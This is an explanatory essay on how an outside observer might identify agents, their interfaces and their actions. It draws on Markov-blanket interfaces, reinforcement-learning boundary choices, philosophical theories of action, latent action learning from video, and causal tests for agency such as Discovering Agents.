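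The version by Rosas and colleagues also allows for memory. With Friston's kind of Markov blanket, the inside can carry information about the outside only if the blanket's present state carries it too. A dog breaks this condition if it remembers where it buried a bone while looking at something else and doing nothing about the bone. The dog is no problem for the newer version, which only requires the interface to carry what each side's past adds to the prediction of the other side's next state.

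They prove that every division of a system into two parts has exactly one smallest interface of this kind, apart from the choice of names. The air in the toy room and the front half of the beetle each have one. Finding an interface is therefore not evidence of having found an agent.

Rosas and colleagues propose a way to tell which divisions suit this description. Once the observer knows both pasts, the next state of the agent and the next state of the environment should give no further information about each other. If they do, the number of bits they share measures what the interface misses. For example, suppose that the agent and the environment each look like a fresh coin toss at every step, but the two tosses always match. Neither past helps to predict the other side's next toss, so the rule gives only one possible action and one possible observation, which amounts to no influence, even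 though the two sides share one bit per step. The shared bit might appear because the record is too coarse. If a lamp lights a hundredth of a second after somebody closes its switch, the two seem to change together in a record with one entry per second. The shared bit might also reflect a real feature of the whole system that doesn't break down into influences of one part on the other.

In the toy room, this measure is the same for every boundary. The three links fail independently, so the interface misses nothing wherever the observer draws the boundary. The amount of information the interface carries doesn't distinguish the boundaries either. Whichever variable the observer separates from the other two, about 0.21 bits per step leave it and 0.33 bits enter it.

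An observer who can't see the whole system may also mistake a predictor for a cause. Suppose the record contains only a barometer's readings and whether it rained. A low reading helps to predict rain, so under the rule the barometer has at least two actions, although moving the needle wouldn't make it rain. Rosas and colleagues accept that, unless the observer sees the whole system, their groups reflect predictive relationships and don't necessarily show what would happen if something were changed.

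### Exact equality and real data

If state b in the four-state example made the next bit 1 with probability 0.89 instead of 0.9, the agent would then have three actions: {a}, {b} and {c, d}.

The observer needs about ten observations of each state to tell a probability of 0.9 from one of 0.2. Telling 0.90 from 0.89 takes roughly 15,000 of each, using a test with a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting this one. A finite record can show that two states have different effects, but not that their effects are exactly equal. The observer will therefore tend to find more actions as the data accumulate.

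Treating nearly equal probabilities as equal doesn't sort states into distinct groups. If the tolerance is 0.02, then 0.90 matches 0.88 and 0.88 matches 0.86, but 0.90 doesn't match 0.86. The observer could divide the scale into fixed intervals instead, but then two almost identical states may fall on either side of a dividing line. Either way, the number of actions depends on the observer's choice of tolerance or intervals as well as on the data.

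### Waste heat

Even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities, the rule has a more serious problem because it counts every influence. A laptop displays 63 whether it calculates 5 × 12 + 3 or 9 × 7. But the two calculations use the transistors differently and warm the surrounding air in slightly different ways, so they are different actions under the exact definition. Almost any change inside the machine alters the heat it gives off somewhere, so the list of its actions becomes nearly as long as the list of its states. The same is true of a beetle, because all its internal processes give off some heat.

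John Wentworth proposes considering the agent from further away. He divides the world into the agent, the things far from it, and the noisy variables in between. A user across the room can't detect the voltage in one transistor, because the air and everything else on the way destroy that information. Similarly, once we know the total mass, momentum and centre of mass of each of two distant stars, we can learn almost nothing about the plasma in one from the details of the plasma in the other. Wentworth takes an agent's actions to be the summary of its state that is still relevant to distant things despite the noise in between. Its observations are the summary of those distant things that is still relevant to the agent.

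If observations are facts about the environment, it matters little exactly where the agent begins on the sensing side, because the eye, the photoreceptors and the optic nerve carry much the same information about distant objects. This also allows for an agent being mistaken about its own observations, since noise may garble those facts before they reach it.

Suppose the four-state agent's bit passes through ten links before it reaches anything distant, and each link flips it one time in ten. The probabilities 0.90, 0.89 and 0.20 become about 0.543, 0.542 and 0.468. A distant observer needs about 700 observations of each state to tell a from c, and about 3.4 million to tell a from b. With 10,000 observations, this observer would almost certainly find two actions. But the noise has shrunk both differences by the same factor without removing either, so a test for exactly equal probabilities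 would still give three actions. Wentworth's idea is a good reason to use a tolerance, but it doesn't determine how large the tolerance should be.

Noise also doesn't remove waste heat entirely. It scrambles the pattern of the heat, but energy is conserved, so the total amount can still matter far away. The summary of a star consists of such totals. Nobody can read the number on the laptop's screen from fifty metres away, but the laptop has still warmed the room.

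An agent whose effects are all local is a harder case. Suppose someone plays solitaire in a locked cellar for an hour and then puts the cards back in their original order. Nothing distant depends on which cards they moved, so the summary has only one possible value and the player has no actions. Wentworth allows the observer to adjust what counts as far away, and the distance needn't be physical. If the cards count as far away, the moves are actions again. But the player's hands also warm the cards, so the warmth would count too. The observer needs a standard that includes the moves and excludes the warmth, and it is hard to see how to choose one without already knowing that the moves are the player's actions.

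### Moving the interface

Engineers face a milder version of this choice whenever they build a learning system. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers programs that learn to play Atari games from the screen. These programs commonly shrink the image before they pass it to the neural network that evaluates each move. One can treat the shrinking as the agent's first step or as the environment's last. The program runs identically either way, but a "state" is a full-resolution screen in one description and a small, blurry one in the other. Jiang lists which of the standard quantities depend on this choice:

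| Quantity | What it is | Depends on the boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Value functions of a policy | Expected future reward from a given state, or from a given state and action, under that policy | Yes |
| Optimal value functions | The same under the best policy | Yes |
| Optimal policy and its return | The best rule for choosing actions, and what it earns on average from the start | Yes |
| Bellman operators | Rules that compute a state's value from the next reward and the next state's value | Yes |
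| Bellman errors | How far a proposed value function is from satisfying such a rule | Yes |
| Return of a fixed policy | What a given policy earns on average from the start | No |

The best achievable return changes with the boundary, as it did in the toy room. If the program earns 1 point for each coin toss it guesses correctly, and shrinking the screen removes the one pixel that shows the result, the best policy earns 1 point per toss with the full screen and 0.5 on average with the small one. A program that always guesses heads averages 0.5 per toss with either screen, which anyone can check by running it and averaging its rewards.

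The choice also affects what theorists can prove about a learner's performance. Jiang's smallest example has one possible action and two equally likely situations, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The learner can't distinguish the situations, and the only value function available to it assigns 0.5 to both. If the environment merges them before the learner sees them, there is a single situation with a true value of 0.5, and the standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If the agent does the merging, the true values are 1 and 0, so the function is wrong by 0.5 in each situation. The mean squared error is then 0.25, and the guarantee falls to 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. The learner still earns 0.5 on average, but the guarantee is uninformative because rewards are never negative.

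Jiang replaces this analysis with one that doesn't depend on the boundary, first for such one-step problems and then for Fitted Q-Iteration. That algorithm repeatedly fits a new value function to the reward just received plus the value of the best next action according to the previous function, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. The usual analysis requires the fitted values to be correct in every state. Jiang requires only that, for each candidate function, another candidate matches the fitting target on average in all the mixtures of situations that the relevant policies can produce, along with a condition that lets least-squares fitting find it. These conditions imply that some candidate f* reproduces itself under the update. After k rounds, the learned policy earns at least

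v(f*) − (2/(1 − γ)) × (√(Cε)/(1 − γ) + γᵏVₘₐₓ).

Here v(f*) is the return of the policy that f* recommends, ε is an upper limit on the fitting error in each round, C measures how well the data cover the relevant situations, and Vₘₐₓ is the largest possible value. None of these terms requires specifying where the agent begins. The drawback is that the comparison is with f*'s policy rather than the best possible policy, which depends on the agent's boundary.

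Jiang proves in the same paper that ordinary data can't always reveal whether a learner's candidate functions include the true value function. If no Atari screen ever appears twice, a reward that depends on a coin toss looks just like a reward that depends on some obscure feature of the screen. Someone who could return the game to the same screen several times could soon tell which it was. An observer who wants to group a brain's states by their effects has a similar problem, because a brain is hardly ever in exactly the same state twice.

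Moving the interface can also make good behaviour look careless. Jiang describes a game in which the early moves determine how likely a player is to win a point at the end. He then changes the ending so that chance puts the player in one of two rooms, each with a different winning button. A learner who can't tell the rooms apart faces the same problem as before. An expert who can tell them apart always presses the right button and wins regardless of the early moves, so has no reason to play them well. Anyone who assumes the expert sees only what the learner sees will misread those moves, and the learner will gain nothing by copying them.

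The interface may also change during an agent's life. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent's control and understanding grow. For example, a learner driver turns the wheel and watches what the car does, while an experienced driver takes the corner as a single action. An observer might therefore need to derive the interface again as the agent learns.

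### Starting from the interface

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, work in the opposite direction from Biehl and Polani. They take the interface as given, in the form of a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations, and derive the states. Two histories count as the same state if they lead to the same predictions. But this depends on what the model is supposed to predict, and they distinguish three kinds of model:

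- An environment model predicts future observations for any sequence of future actions.
- An agent model predicts future actions for any sequence of future observations.
- A joint model predicts the actions and observations that the two will actually produce together.

In the paper's example, the environment has one hidden bit. Action 0 resets the bit to the result of a fair coin toss, and action 1 holds it unchanged. After each action, the agent receives a reading of the bit that is sometimes wrong. The agent follows a fixed routine. It resets the bit, holds it once, holds it a second time if the reading after the first hold was 1, and then resets it again.

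The agent model needs three states, one for each stage of the routine, while the environment model needs infinitely many. Suppose the reading is wrong one time in ten. A reading of 1 after a reset makes the odds 9 to 1 that the bit is 1, and if the agent keeps holding the bit and reading 1, the odds rise to 81 to 1, 729 to 1 and so on. Each value of the odds gives a different prediction for the next reading, so each is a different state. The joint model needs only five states, because this agent never holds the bit more than twice in a row.

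Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted environment model, which makes predictions only for actions the agent might take and marks every other action as unsupported. In the example, this model has six states, the joint model's five plus one for unsupported actions. They prove that the joint model always determines the restricted one, though it doesn't generally determine the full environment model. An observer who watches this agent for long enough can learn the joint model and derive the restricted one from it, but will never see what happens after a third hold.

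## Telling an action from an event that merely happens

An agent's interface includes every way the agent affects its surroundings, but not all of these effects result from its actions. A beetle may leave a leaf because it jumps or because the wind blows it off, and the leaf springs back either way. An observer who has found the beetle and derived its interface still has to tell whether it jumped or was blown off.

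### The philosophers' distinction

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what distinguishes someone raising their arm from their arm merely going up, as it might if somebody tickled them in their sleep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a common answer in the time of Descartes and Hume was that desires or acts of will cause actions but not other events.

Donald Davidson published his version of this causal theory in 1963, and it is probably still the most widely accepted. On his account, a movement is an action only if a reason causes it, and a reason consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the Barber. He wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and he believes he can get both there. Either desire would make sense of the visit. Davidson argued that Larry went for the haircut, and not for the soda, only if his desire for a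 haircut was what caused him to go.

Causation by the right desire and belief isn't enough to make a movement an action, as Davidson himself showed. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. The right desire and belief have caused the right movement, but he didn't let go on purpose. Some philosophers reply that the intention must be the immediate cause of the movement. Others require the movement to be sensitive to new information. The climber's movement isn't, because his hands would have opened in the same way even if he had noticed a safety latch on the rope. Harry Frankfurt required the agent to guide the movement while it is happening.

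This theory is about what people do intentionally, but ants that build a nest also act, in a sense in which a fire that burns a log does not. The observer needs a criterion that includes the ants and leaves out the fire, and causal influence is too broad. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, mention a loose sense in which agency is everywhere, even in a river that wears away rocks. They narrow it by requiring an agent to build a model of its surroundings and use it in later interactions, but they require so little of a model that a system of four electrons could qualify.

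### A world in which the rules settle everything

A Markov chain contains variables and transition probabilities, and none of the variables is labelled "desire" or "belief". The rules also account for every transition, as they do in the Game of Life, so there is nothing left for an agent to make happen. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* presents this difficulty as a dilemma: either the laws of physics don't determine everything, or there are no agents. Adding randomness to the laws doesn't make room for agents, because a random event isn't the agent's doing either.

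Davidson would have rejected the dilemma. On the causal theory, a reason can be one of the physical causes of an action, and the action doesn't have to add anything to what the laws already produce. This is a good defense of human agency, but it doesn't give an observer a way to identify which causes are reasons.

Biehl and Polani start instead from the observation that people tend to use the word "action" for events that come from a bounded thing, such as a body, whose workings are hidden or poorly understood. These events are hard to predict. People understand sunrises well enough to predict them and don't call them actions. Biehl and Polani therefore treat unpredictability as the mark of an action. To avoid depending on what a particular person knows, they look for events that nothing else in the system could predict.

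### The four conditions

Consider one possible history of the world, and in it an entity, meaning a pattern from the observer's entity-set, that is present at steps t and t+1. Under the definition in Biehl and Polani, this entity performs an action at step t if there is a second entity, also present at both steps, such that:

1. the second entity occurs in a different history, which has a probability above zero;
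2. the two entities occupy the same variables at step t;
3. everything outside them is the same in both histories at step t;
4. the two entities differ at step t+1.

The action is the state of the first entity at step t+1, and the corresponding state of the second is the "co-action". The conditions are symmetrical, so if the first entity acts, the second does too. The comparison is necessary because an entity is a complete pattern that includes its own future. That entity could not have done anything else, so the observer has to ask what a different entity in its place would have done.

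The third condition makes the action unpredictable. Everything outside the entity is in the same state at step t in both histories, so it can't indicate which future is coming. Even an observer inside the system who could once tell the two entities apart must have forgotten the difference by step t. A stricter test would require the surroundings to match for several steps before the action.

In the original example, the beetle on a row of cells went to cell 2 or cell 4 depending on which side the light was on. The surroundings differ between these two histories, so under this condition the pair doesn't make either move an action. If the light is the same in both histories, and the beetle goes left when it is hungry and right when it isn't, both moves are actions. Biehl and Polani call them extent actions because the beetle ends up occupying different variables in the two histories. In a value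 action, the entities occupy the same variables but give them different values, as when a lamp that stays in one place is on in one history and off in the other.

A glider in the Game of Life also acts, provided that the entity-set counts the surrounding dead cells as part of the glider, because a glider and its mirror image can occupy the same five-by-five square of an otherwise empty grid and look different one step later. The definition does not require a purpose. Biehl and Polani intend goals to be a further condition on agents.

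### Four cases with bits

In the perception-action loop, the agent occupies the same variables in every history, so all its actions are value actions and the test becomes a single formula. Let M′ be the agent's next state and E the environment's present state. Biehl and Polani show that actions occur at a given step exactly when H(M′|E), the uncertainty about M′ that remains once E is known, is above zero. This is the case when the same environment state can lead to at least two different next states of the agent, which is what an action requires. Bertschinger and colleagues had proposed the same quantity in 2008 as a measure of non-heteronomy, which means that the environment does not determine the agent.

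We can compare four rules for M′ when M and E are independent fair bits. The second and fourth rules set M′ to the XOR of M and E, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.

| Rule | Bits of uncertainty about M′ if E is known | If M is known too | Action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M′ copies E | 0 | 0 | No |
| M′ = M XOR E | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| M′ is a fresh coin toss | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| M′ = M XOR E, and the environment also holds a copy of M | 0 | 0 | No |

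The agent that copies E is like a weathervane, since its surroundings determine everything it does. In the XOR agent's world, nothing is random once the starting state is fixed, but when E is 1, the next state can still be 0 or 1, depending on M, and E contains no information about M. So a deterministic world can contain actions, as long as the agent has a state that its surroundings don't reveal.

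In the fourth case, the environment has an extra bit that starts out equal to M and follows the same rule. The agent works as before and doesn't interact with the copy, but its behaviour no longer counts as an action because it can be predicted from something outside the agent. This is hard to accept when applied to Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, who shares her world with a second robot that has the same program and history. Neither robot would perform any actions, as long as each belongs to the other's environment.

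The entropy is an average over the environment's states, so it can obscure that an agent acts only some of the time. For example, if M′ is 1 only when M and E are both 1, the average is half a bit. The next state is always 0 when E is 0, so there is no action, but there is a full bit of uncertainty when E is 1.

In the toy room, the strip's next state has 0.47 bits of uncertainty given the air, all from the one-in-ten failures. When the air is cold, the strip may become straight, as it should, or stay bent because it is stuck. Both outcomes count as actions because either could happen, so a strip that never failed would not act. The strip and boiler together score 1.47 bits. Without failures they would still score 1 bit, because the boiler's next state depends on the strip's present position, which the observer can't infer from the present air temperature. The observer can infer it from the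 previous air temperature, so a faultless thermostat scores 0 if the surroundings must match for two steps. By this measure, the thermostat acts only through its faults and delays, which conflicts with what people ordinarily mean when they say that it switches the boiler on.

### Noise

No one can predict a random event that is independent of everything else, so the definition counts every such event in an entity as an action. Biehl and Polani acknowledge that this is counterintuitive. They leave it to other parts of the theory to exclude noise, either the choice of entity-set or a requirement that agents pursue goals.

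The entity-set excludes pure noise if the observer uses the integration measure from *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*. Independent coin tosses don't make one another more probable, so a run of them has an integration of 0 and isn't an entity. But even a slight regularity is enough to make a pattern an entity. Suppose a bit keeps its value 51% of the time and otherwise flips. The pattern "1, then 1" has a probability of 0.255, compared with 0.25 if the steps were independent, which gives an integration of about 0.03 bits. The pattern is therefore an entity, and it acts, because "0, then 0" could have occurred in its place.

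Goals may be a better way to tell actions from mere events, since independent random events don't usually help to achieve anything. But Biehl and Polani had no formal definition of goal pursuit, and they point out that random number generators may be a counterexample. A footballer taking a penalty benefits from choosing a side at random, and kicking the ball to the left is certainly an action.

The footballer is also a problem for a simpler repair, which is to subtract the uncertainty about M′ that remains when both M and E are known. This correctly leaves the XOR agent with its full bit and reduces the coin toss to 0, but it also reduces the footballer's choice to 0 if that choice is truly random.

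### Doing nothing

A sentry who lets an intruder walk past has arguably done something, even if the sentry didn't move. Philosophers disagree about whether such omissions are actions. The case is awkward for Davidson, because on his account every action is a bodily movement. A theorist who lists the possible actions in a game or for a robot can include "wait", but an outside observer has no such list.

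Under Biehl and Polani's definition, staying still counts as an action under the same conditions as moving. A sentry who keeps quiet is acting if, in exactly the same surroundings, he could have been in a different state of mind and would then have raised the alarm. The definition handles this case well, but it also attributes actions to things that can't do anything else. Suppose M is a fair bit that never changes and is independent of the environment E. Its next state M′ always equals M, so H(M′|E) is 1 bit at every step. The pattern "always 1" therefore acts at every step, because "always 0" could have been there instead. A boulder also acts if the entity-set includes another boulder that could have filled the same space.

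The boulder example shows that the definition replaces the agent with a different one instead of giving the same agent a different choice. The replacement seems reasonable for the sentry, since we think of the quiet sentry and the shouting one as the same person, but not for the boulder. The four conditions don't distinguish the two cases.

Biehl and Polani's definition also requires both entities to exist at step t+1, so carrying on isn't an action if a creature's only alternative was to dissolve. In Randall Beer's study of the glider, by contrast, an entity's continued existence was enough.

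### Unpredictable to whom?

Another approach defines actions relative to an observer. Biehl and Polani say their definition is compatible with the "as-if" actions of Simon McGregor, who published equations for as-if agency in 2017. An action under Biehl and Polani's definition looks like an action to every possible observer within the system. Other events look like actions to some observers and like predictable events to others.

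One can express this by replacing E in the formula with whatever the observer knows. In the first of the four cases, M′ copies E, so someone who sees E has no uncertainty about M′, while someone who doesn't see it has a full bit of uncertainty. The same event is therefore an as-if action only for the second person. This change also improves the fourth case, because if the copy of M is in a locked drawer, the agent still acts from the point of view of everyone without a key.

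The drawback is that learning more about a system can only reduce the number of events that count as its actions. A child may think a vending machine decides whether to give change, while the engineer knows it has run out of coins. That seems right for the machine, but people who know Larry well can predict when he will go to Gus for a haircut, and going is still his action. On Davidson's account, knowing someone's reasons helps explain an action without making it any less of one. The strict definition is less vulnerable to this objection because it requires only that the surroundings leave some uncertainty. If they make Larry's visit 99% certain, 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain and the visit counts as an action. But this also means the number of bits doesn't measure how much of an agent Larry is.

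### The predictive gap

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, also use prediction to characterise agency, but they look for something that a coin toss lacks. In their account, the system itself compresses its microscopic states, such as the states of the molecules in a cell, into a few large-scale variables, which they call internal coarse-graining. These variables in turn restrict what the molecules do, which they call downward causation. They don't use this term to mean that a new force overrides physics.

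Horibe and Suzuki define two gaps. The internal gap is the difference between the large-scale state that the system anticipates and the one that occurs. For example, bacteria normally swim towards sugars and amino acids. But when concentrations are high enough to upset a cell's acidity or water balance, its actual state departs from the anticipated one, and the bacterium turns away. The external gap is the difference between the system's own dynamics and an outside observer's model of it. Horibe and Suzuki stress that this gap is not just prediction error. An observer's model might match a system perfectly because an engineer built the system to fit the model, and they don't count such a system as an agent.

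An agent must have the complete loop and generate its own constraints instead of receiving them from a designer. Horibe and Suzuki apply this test to several cases. A rolling stone has neither half of the loop. The Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine's speed, has feedback but doesn't compress information. The toy thermostat presumably fails for the same reason. Large language models have both halves, but their designers supply the objective. Bacteria qualify as minimal agents, and humans are at the top of the scale.

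Horibe and Suzuki's account excludes noise, because a coin anticipates nothing. It also allows an agent to fail. A person with an anxiety disorder may keep anticipating threats that never occur, and Horibe and Suzuki count this as agency that is regulating badly. But their account classifies whole systems and doesn't determine which of a bacterium's movements are actions. It also depends on facts that a record of behaviour may not contain. Two physically identical cells would differ in agency if one had evolved and a laboratory had assembled the other to a specification. Horibe and Suzuki suggest changing the environment and checking whether the system reorganises itself in a way that no fixed model captures. Their example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which switches off genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because in its usual surroundings warmth comes before a loss of oxygen.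 When experimenters reversed that relationship, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. This is good evidence that physics didn't fix the response, but the change occurred in a population over many generations, not in a single cell.

### Inferring actions from video

Engineers want to recover actions without labels because the internet has an enormous amount of video of people and machines doing things, but hardly any of it comes with a record of the muscle or motor commands. Latent action learning tries to infer something equivalent to these commands from the video alone.

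The usual method trains two neural networks together. The inverse model receives two successive frames and produces a short code, called the latent action. The forward model predicts the later frame from only the earlier frame and the code, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. If the code is too short to contain the whole later frame, the inverse model has to use it to encode what can't be predicted from the earlier frame alone. Engineers then train a policy to predict the codes from the frames, and use a small set of labelled examples to translate the codes into real actions.

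In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to 2019 work by Edwards and colleagues. Schmidt and Jiang's LAPO (2023) simplified it and was the first version to succeed on a difficult set of video games. In games like these, and in films of a robot against a still background, the agent's actions cause most of the changes, so the code often matches them.

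The code is similar to Biehl and Polani's definition, since it contains the information about the next frame that can't be predicted from the present one. It has the same weakness, because any unpredictable change in the picture qualifies. Suppose a frame has 100 black or white pixels, 10 showing a robot arm and 90 showing a television behind it. At each step, the arm's pixels either all flip or all stay the same, with equal probability, and the television's pixels independently do the same. The code can hold only one bit. The forward model's best guess for each pixel the code doesn't cover is halfway between black and white, which gives a squared error of 0.25. A code for the arm leaves a total error of 22.5, while a code for the television leaves only 2.5, so training favours the television. A two-bit code would include both, but it wouldn't show which bit was the arm's.

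### When the background moves

Nikulin and colleagues tested this with four simulated bodies: a cheetah, a walker, a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. They collected 5,000 recordings of each. They played 60 videos behind the bodies, shook the camera and varied the bodies' colours. They chose the hardest setting at which a policy given all the true actions could still learn to perform almost as well as the expert. They measured the codes by training a linear probe, a simple formula for estimating the true action from the code.

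LAPO did badly. Removing the step that forces its codes into a fixed set of values helped a great deal with plain backgrounds but hardly at all with moving ones. A shorter code may even make things worse, because the background can be the easiest thing to encode. Nikulin and colleagues therefore lengthened the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. They also let the inverse model compare frames up to ten steps apart, predicted more abstract features instead of pixels, and randomly shifted and rotated the training images. The probe's results improved eightfold, but the policies' performance only about doubled. A probe can show that a code contains the action, but not that it separates the action from everything else.

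True action labels improved performance much more. When Nikulin and colleagues used labels for 2.5% of the data while training the codes, the policies reached 44% of the score of policies trained on all the labels, more than four times as much as without this supervision. Even then, a decoder could reconstruct the background videos from the networks' internal representations. In another test, they trained on three of the bodies and used labels from the fourth. This worked no better than training from scratch on the fourth body's labels alone.

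Other studies confirm the problem and try different remedies. In *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025), LAPO's performance fell by a factor of 2.7 with moving backgrounds and 4.4 when the camera and colours varied too. Dividing the picture into objects recovered about half of the loss in each case. *Segment to Focus* (2026) formally states that the code should capture how the agent's state changes and nothing about how the rest of the world changes. Its method, MaskLAM, predicts only the agent's pixels, so it needs a mask showing where the agent is. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) analyses a linear version of these models and finds that outside changes can enter the code because the model is trained to reconstruct the next frame.

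In *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about the background the codes contain. A linear probe of LAPO's code could recover up to 79% of the variance in the pattern of background change. The researchers also froze either the background's motion or the agent's and compared how much the code responded to each. The background accounted for 76% of the combined response in LAPO and 40% in LAOM, the improved model from Nikulin and colleagues.

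The paper's own method, Agent-State LAM, compresses each frame into a short description, which is trained to match its own frame better than nearby frames of the same video. A separate, pretrained vision model supplies each frame's features, and the description can match them anywhere in the picture. The robot's exact pose helps to identify the right frame, but a wall or the robot's colour doesn't, because it appears in all the nearby frames. The table gives the background's share of the response, averaged over the four bodies, and the probe's error for the hopper.

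| Method | Help besides the video | Background's share | Error for the hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | None | 76% | 16.55 |
| LAOM | None | 40% | 2.70 |
| MaskLAM | Masks showing the agent | 19% | 2.41 |
| LAOM with labels | 128,000 true actions | 25% | 0.78 |
| Agent-State LAM | A pretrained vision model, and the assumption that the agent's pose is what changes most distinctively | 9% | 1.14 |

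Both parts of the method matter, since the error for the hopper rises to 3.32 without the frame-matching task and to 3.46 without the compression. When Xie and colleagues sped up the background videos 16-fold, the error was 1.50, compared with 3.40 for LAOM. The method also reduced errors on six sets of videos of real robots, though codes trained with true actions had much lower errors. On one set, Bridge, the normalised error fell from 0.75 to 0.50, compared with 0.28 when training with true actions. Wrist rotations and gripper commands were especially hard to recover, probably because they barely change the picture.

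Models not designed to find actions can also do well by this kind of measure. In *LARY* (2026), a benchmark for recovering actions from video, general vision models beat specialised latent action models. *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026) later reported 71.77% accuracy in classifying actions on the same benchmark, compared with 70.75% for the best earlier latent action model, and an average error of 0.25 instead of 0.37 in estimating robot movements. These results come from probes that researchers train on labelled actions, so they show only that someone who already knows which actions to look for can recover them from the models.

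Agent-State LAM comes closest to working without labels, but its assumption would probably fail if a second robot were moving in the background, because the second robot's pose would identify the frame just as well. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) simulates this situation. It models the change the agent controls as a matrix multiplied by the agent's action, models the disturbance from other agents as another matrix multiplied by their actions, and varies the size of the disturbance. If both robots change the picture by about the same amount, a good code will contain the actions of both, and the observer will still have to work out which actions belong to which robot.

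## Testing for decisions by intervening

A recording shows what a system did, but an observer who can interfere with the system can also find out what it would do in different circumstances. The philosopher Philip Pettit, drawing on work with Christian List, describes a robot that tidies a surface by putting fallen bottles upright. To be an agent, the robot has to cope with bottles of different sizes and shapes, at different distances and in different directions. Watching it set one bottle upright proves little, because a machine that always makes the same sweep with its arm would also succeed if the bottle lay in the right place. The observer learns more by moving the bottle and seeing whether the robot still succeeds.

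Even then, a robot can pass by following a fixed rule that gives the right movement for each position of the bottle. The observer could instead cross the robot's motor wires, so that every command to turn left turns it right. A robot with a fixed program will keep driving away from the bottle, while one that learns from its failures will start to steer the other way. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) treat this kind of adaptation as the mark of an agent.

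### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues define agents as things that "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way". They start from Daniel Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent's behaviour. A firm sets a price because it expects that price to bring in the most profit, so it would choose another if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

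Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up in the square it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right square 90% of the time and in the left square the rest of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. The observer can change the ice, the cheese or both:

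| Mouse ends up where it chose | Cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change will switch to the left if the observer changes only the ice or only the cheese. If the observer changes both, the mouse should keep choosing right, so an observer who tried only that would wrongly conclude that neither matters to the mouse.

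An ordinary causal graph of this world has three nodes. D is the direction the mouse chooses, X is the square it ends up in, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. One arrow runs from D to X and another from X to U. A mechanised causal graph adds a node for each variable's mechanism, which is Kenton and colleagues' term for the rule that sets the variable. The mechanism of D is the mouse's policy, D̃. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, X̃, and the mechanism of U is the usual location of the cheese, Ũ. Each mechanism has an arrow to its own variable. X̃ and Ũ also have arrows to D̃, because the mouse changes its policy when the slipperiness or the cheese's usual location changes. No arrow runs from D̃ to X̃ or Ũ, because changing the mouse's policy affects neither of them.

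Methods for learning causal graphs commonly assume that no mechanism depends on another. For example, one country may be more mountainous than another, but the law relating altitude to air temperature is the same in both. Kenton and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for agents, because an agent's policy depends on the mechanisms that determine what its actions will achieve.

### Changing a rule and changing one event

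The arrow from Ũ to D̃ seems to run backwards in time, since the mouse chooses a direction before it finds out whether there is any cheese. The arrow is possible because the mouse has been on the ice before. If the observer intervenes on a mechanism by moving the cheese in every trial, the mouse can learn about the change and adapt. If the observer intervenes only on an ordinary variable, by moving the cheese in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse will choose as usual.

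*Discovering Agents* takes this distinction from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which separates interventions made before the players choose their policies from those made afterwards. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends it to games in which each agent sees only some of the interventions. This matters when an observer tests several agents together, because one of them may adapt to a change that another doesn't know about.

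Kenton and colleagues show how to get a mechanised graph from a record of repeated trials. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Its first choice affects its first reward, and both affect the policy it uses for its second choice. If the observer leaves the first choice and reward out of the graph, the first round's payout rule has a direct arrow to the second policy. The observer then merges the two policies into one node and the two rounds' payout rules into another. The observer sets a merged node in both rounds but reads its value only in the second. The resulting graph has an arrow from the payout rule to the policy, although every arrow in the original record points forward in time.

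*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) develops this procedure into a general framework. The framework starts with a model of how a system changes at each step, including how it learns, and derives a model of the system's stable behaviour after learning has finished. Not every model derived this way represents an agent.

### Labelling decisions and utilities

The first of the three algorithms in *Discovering Agents* draws the mechanised graph from experiments:

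1. Choose two nodes, W and V. Hold all the other nodes fixed, change W, and see whether the probabilities for V change. If they do for any setting of the other nodes, draw an arrow from W to V. Repeat this for every pair of nodes in both directions.
2. Check that exactly one mechanism points to each ordinary variable and that no arrow runs from an ordinary variable to a mechanism. If this check fails, the graph is not a mechanised causal graph.
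3. For each arrow from one mechanism, W̃, to another, Ṽ, run two tests. In one, make every variable that W directly affects ignore its causes, and see whether Ṽ still responds to W̃. In the other, do the same to every variable that V directly affects. The arrow is "terminal" if Ṽ still responds when W has no effects but stops responding when V has none.

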